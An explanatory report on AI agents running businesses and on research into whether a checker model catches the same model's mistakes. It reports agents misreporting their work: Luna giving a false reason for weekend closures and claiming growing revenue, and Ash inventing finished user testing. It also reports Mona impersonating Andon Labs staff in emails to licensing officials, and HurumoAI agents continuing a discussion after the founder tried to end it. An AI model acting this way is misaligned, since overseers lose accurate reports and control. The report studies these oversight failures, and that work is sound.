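Luna soon lost track of its scheduling tool and began keeping the staff schedule in its own notes, which became a mess. The shop then closed on weekends, and customers who came found it shut. When Andon Labs asked why, Luna said it had decided to give the team a break, but the scheduling tool showed that Luna had assigned people to work on those days. Andon Labs could discover the real reason because it could check the tool as well as Luna's explanation.

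Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and acted only after a reminder, even though the rule was clear and late shifts were easy to count.

Business was also poor. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna claimed in a post called *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing. But in September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to an SFGate report that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

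The café's lead agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet service, found suppliers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. Mona was much worse at purchasing. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas began displaying its strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

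The baristas were able to correct Mona, the manager agent, because they were in the kitchen, but they usually saw a mistake only when the delivery arrived. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. Mona also impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, and the baristas had no way of seeing those emails.

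Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs says Mona repeated orders because the earlier ones had dropped out of its limited context window. If she is right, a second agent reading the same recent messages would not have helped much, but a purchasing tool that showed the last month's orders probably would have. Anthropic's inventory system did something similar for Claudius.

By mid-May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to Associated Press figures in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of that spending was on setup. But the café still wasn't profitable in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

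These businesses provide little evidence of whether one agent can supervise another. The published mistakes are mostly Luna's and Mona's, and humans noticed them. The accounts don't describe what the subagents got wrong or whether the lead agent corrected their mistakes.

### A start-up with an agent as chief executive

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a software company, HurumoAI, in 2025 and staffed it with AI agents. He described the experience in *Wired* that November and in the podcast *Shell Game*. An agent named Kyle Law was chief executive, and another, Ash Roy, was head of technology. In practice Ratliff supervised them both, because the agents did little unless someone prompted them.

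Ash once phoned Ratliff to report that the company had finished a round of user testing and made its mobile app much faster. None of this had happened. The agents kept written memories of their conversations, so they could record an invented achievement and later treat it as fact. Ratliff, the human founder, could tell that there had been no testing, but an agent in Kyle's position, reading the same memories, would have had little reason to doubt them.

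The agents could also be hard to stop. When Ratliff joked in the company's chat that their talk of hiking sounded like a staff retreat, they began to plan one and exchanged more than 150 messages. Ratliff's attempts to end the discussion only prompted more replies, and Kyle's title did not help. The discussion stopped when the agents had used up their $30 of credit. Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student who was helping Ratliff, then wrote a program for running meetings that limited how many times each agent could speak.

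## Whether a checker from the same model misses the same mistakes

Anthropic partly blamed Seymour Cash's weak oversight on *shared blind spots*, mistakes that worker and checker both tend to miss. Two instances of a model learned from the same training data, so if one never learned that a law bans onion futures, the other didn't either. A second instance should be better at catching slips, such as a skipped step, than gaps in what the model learned, because output varies from run to run and the second instance may not skip the same step.

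### How many mistakes get through

Let $e$ be the share of tasks that the worker gets wrong, and $m$ the chance that the checker misses a mistake the worker has made. The share of tasks that end with an unnoticed mistake is

$$e \times m.$$

Suppose a worker gets 10% of tasks wrong and the checker misses 20% of those mistakes. Then 2% of tasks end with an unnoticed mistake. If the checker shares the worker's blind spots and misses 70% instead, that rises to 7%. The checker still catches three in ten mistakes, but a developer who expected 2% would get three and a half times as many bad results.

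The value of $m$ has to be estimated from the worker's real mistakes, because a checker that catches 80% of the mistakes a tester plants may catch far fewer of the mistakes its own model makes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the same quantity in terms of correlation. If two models judge the same claims, with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, they are both wrong with probability

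$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, which is 2% for error rates of 10% and 20%. At those rates, every 0.1 of correlation adds 1.2 percentage points to the overlap, so the 7% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42.

A developer can look for a checker that is more accurate or one whose errors are less like the worker's. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, mostly by reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim (8.9%, against 9.8% for same-family pairs). With a second way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The rate of shared mistakes ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual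 pairs, so family alone is a poor basis for choosing a checker. These results don't settle whether exact copies miss the same mistakes, because two models from one family still differ.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a tester asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one, and if both models do this, they share an error. The method misses the error if both models say yes only to "larger", because those answers are as consistent as the correct ones. In the models' text answers, the method found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. A harness could try something similar with a manager agent, asking it in one context whether to grant a refund and in another whether to refuse it.

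### Different models make many of the same mistakes

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models agreed on errors more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. The more accurate models did so even when they came from different companies.

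Shared mistakes distort grading. When Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. As a result, grades were too high for models less accurate than the grading model, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate ones.

Those models are now old, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar problem in a panel of nine model judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in such a panel gives

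$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% if their errors were independent. Adding more similar judges would help little, because at this correlation even an unlimited panel is equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

Models can make the same mistakes because some tasks are hard for all of them, even without shared training. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models chains of programming requests. All ten failed the same 16% of the chains on the first attempt, and all ten completed another 16%. If the failures had been independent, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. The stronger models mostly solved the requests that weaker models could solve, plus some harder ones.

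Human reviewers and review agents miss some of the same bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) compared the two on a set of bugs, half of which people had caught before the code was merged. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. People and the agent together still found more bugs (82.1%) than the agent alone (71.9%).

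A better worker's mistakes are also harder to catch. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) kept the checker fixed and varied the worker. Stronger workers made subtler mistakes, so the checker missed a larger share of them, whether or not the two models had similar weaknesses. The final result can still improve. If the worker gets 4% of tasks wrong instead of 10%, and the checker misses 40% of those mistakes instead of 20%, the share of tasks with an unnoticed mistake falls from 2% to 1.6%.

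### Models judging their own mistakes

A checker may miss its own model's mistakes because it is lenient with every model's work, or because it shares a blind spot that makes those mistakes harder for it to catch than other models' mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these causes. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were.

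All six models accepted their own mistakes more readily than the others'. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, depending on the model. At these ratios, a checker that accepts half of other models' mistakes would accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

The models also solved the problems again without seeing the first answer. In 79% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, they produced the same error or a compatible one, which a tendency to agree with the proposed answer can't explain. When Jin and colleagues let the models correct themselves over five rounds, the models fixed only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that shared blind spots exist, but weaker evidence of how large they are in today's leading models, which are far more capable than these six.

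Other researchers have measured whether judges give their own model's work higher scores. The results are mixed:

- In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), all eleven models favoured their own conversations, by 2.6 points out of 100 on average. The weakest model gave itself an extra 12.9 points.
- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked their own answers to medical questions 1.22 places higher than other judges did.
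- *K-Bench* (2026) found a large difference between two judges of scientific work. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge but favoured itself by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the two best models in the benchmark. Grok 4.5 favoured itself by only 0.11.
- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own model. It also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own work and nine favoured the other model's.

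These scores are weaker evidence of blind spots than cases where a judge accepts known mistakes, because a judge can prefer its own writing style and still notice every error.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested using a different model as the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors. One review by a fresh instance of Opus found 56 errors. Adding a second Opus review raised the total to 64, while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85.

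GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, also came from a different company than Opus but scored no better than Opus. Opus had also inserted the errors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how well it catches mistakes it made without noticing.

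Review by a copy of the worker also adds little if the worker has already checked its own work thoroughly. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude and OpenAI's Codex each reviewed their own drafts, with opposite results. The paper's most plausible explanation is that Claude Opus 4.7 had already caught most of the mistakes a reviewer could find by reading the code, while Codex had left more of them in its draft.

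### Other explanations for weak oversight

Anthropic also blamed the agents' training to be helpful, and poor prompts may have contributed. A manager could also approve bad requests because it lacks information or because nobody has made its power to refuse clear. A developer could test these explanations by changing one thing at a time, using requests that people have already sorted into good and bad:

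| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | Use an equally accurate and equally strict manager from another developer | It catches more of this worker's mistakes, but no more of other models' mistakes |
| Training to be agreeable | Have the manager decide from a written request, with no conversation | It refuses more of the bad requests whose faults it had already noticed |
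| Missing information | Give the manager the order and purchase records | It refuses more bad requests and still approves the good ones |
| Vague authority | State that the manager may refuse, and have the software enforce its refusals | It blocks more bad requests, though its assessment of them stays the same |
| Poor prompts | Rewrite the rules for approval | The same manager with the same records decides better |

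The manager's written reasoning also helps explain why it approved faulty work. If the reasoning never mentions the fault, the cause could be a blind spot or missing information. If the manager names the fault and approves the work anyway, as Anthropic's software reviewer did before tuning, a blind spot can't be the reason.

There is plenty of evidence that models judge leniently. Jin and colleagues' models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, the most lenient judge's average score was 32 points above the strictest judge's, while judges favored their own model by only 2.6 points on average. But some of this apparent leniency is difficulty in telling good work from bad. When *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers that it had not written, the model readily rejected clearly wrong answers and had more trouble with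 plausible ones.

More information helps only if the checker uses it. Jin and colleagues replaced each medical image with a similar one from another case. The models kept 66% of their wrong approvals and 70% of their correct ones, so their approvals often didn't depend on details of the image. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a programming agent that could run code accepted none of 157 faulty programs, but it also rejected 26 of 143 correct ones (18%). In 168 cases it replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. It ran an original program only once, so running the original programs explains little of its strictness.

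Prompts can make a checker stricter without making it better at telling good work from bad. In the same study, a fuller review prompt led Claude Haiku to reject 7.8 percentage points more of the correct programs, and the stronger Claude Opus to reject 1.9 points more.

Vague authority is harder to assess as an explanation, because these experiments vary what the checker sees but not what it is allowed to do. It probably doesn't explain Seymour's approvals, since Seymour's rules required its consent to every financial decision. Shared ignorance fits the onion contract well, but leniency better explains the exceptions Seymour made after Claudius pleaded for a customer.

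### Independent agents and agents with a lead

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising agents while holding tools, prompts and computing budgets equal. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. In the independent arrangement, several agents worked separately and the harness joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, a lead agent assigned work over several rounds, compared the workers' results and combined them.

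In the best-known result, errors grew 17.2-fold with independent agents but only 4.4-fold with a lead agent. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused relative to a single agent, not counts of wrong answers. Failed tasks increased much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Averaged over the benchmarks, single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks, independent agents on 37.0% and agents with a lead on 46.3%. The growth in errors had no significant effect on success once the analysis controlled for other features of the teams.

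The value of a lead depended heavily on the task. The last two columns show the change in success relative to a single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Independent agents | Agents with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
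| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

In the financial tasks, one worker could read the news, another could read the company's filings and a third could study its operations. PlanCraft requires a short chain of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third worker did anything necessary.

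Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold may not apply to current systems, because the models tested were no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and each trial averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens. When a team splits a budget that small, messages between agents use up much of what each agent needs for its own work. The Terminal-Bench result is also uncertain because each combination ran on only 20 tasks.

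The comparison gives some support to checking by the same model. The teams in the main experiment didn't mix models from different companies, yet having a lead was better than merging the results unread on five of the six benchmarks. The lead especially reduced omissions, where an agent fails to use information it already has, from 24.1% with independent agents to 8.3%. A lead can notice an omission by comparing two reports, even if it has the same gaps in its knowledge as the workers. But on average, having a lead only made up for the damage done by splitting the task.

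In a smaller test on BrowseComp-Plus, teams with a lead and a mixture of models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the strong model. The mixed teams included weaker models, whose errors apparently outweighed the benefit of using different models.

### Reorganising copies of one model

The strongest evidence that copies of a model can help each other comes from mathematics. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol the 23 hardest problems from the ArXivMath benchmark. Independent agents solved 8 of them (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a system that organised the work in phases solved 18 (78%). The model was the same throughout, so it was capable of solving the ten extra problems without further training.

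Lattimer and colleagues explain the gain with *idea basins*, lines of reasoning that agents settle into and don't leave. Agents that work together tend to converge on one idea too early. The phased system first explores alternatives, then has a team check each promising answer. Better exploration can raise the score even if the checkers are no better, so the jump to 78% doesn't measure how well copies catch each other's mistakes. With only 23 problems, chance could also explain part of the five-problem difference between the team of four and the phased system.

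In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), single runs on research tasks stayed within one idea basin for their whole budget. The paper's method splits a run into several branches partway through and clears earlier text from the context. On a puzzle about fitting shapes together, one of four branches moved to a very different solution, while the other three stayed where they were. An automatic score identified the branch that moved, which finished at 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the median ordinary run. So some of the similarity between copies comes from what they have read, which a harness can change without changing the model.

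Some mathematicians already use prompts that have agents work separately before sharing ideas. *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026) includes instructions for a lead with up to 64 agents at once. The lead must not tell most agents which approach it currently favours, and must keep several incompatible approaches going through multiple rounds. Agents develop their ideas separately before sharing them. A proof must survive a hostile review before the lead returns it.

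### From mathematics to business decisions

Checking mathematics is often easier than doing it. Solving an equation may take many steps, but anyone can test a proposed solution by putting it back into the equation. If one agent finds a gap in a proof, the others can examine that step without relying on outside facts or their opinion of the proof's author.

Jin and colleagues note that their medical questions lack this advantage. To check whether an image shows a fracture, a model has to look for the fracture again, and it may make the same error. Many business decisions are similar. A manager that reviews a discount has to estimate how the customer will react, just as the shopkeeper did, and the result may not be known for months. Customers also have a reason to mislead both agents, a difficulty that doesn't arise with mathematical problems.

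Part of a business decision can still be turned into a factual test. Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, first has the model answer again without seeing the proposed answer. If the two answers differ, the model writes a neutral question about the detail that would decide between them. A fresh instance then answers that question from the image without seeing either answer, and the model keeps its approval of the proposed answer only if the observation supports it. This lowered the rate of accepting wrong answers by 14.6 points compared with the best method that only hid the proposed answer, even though every step used the same model.

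In a shop, the equivalent would be to have a fresh agent look up when the parcel arrived, without seeing Claudius's plea for a refund. That would expose a false claim of late delivery. But someone would still have to decide whether a regular customer whose parcel came one day late should get $20 back, and several copies of a model trained to be helpful might all be too generous.
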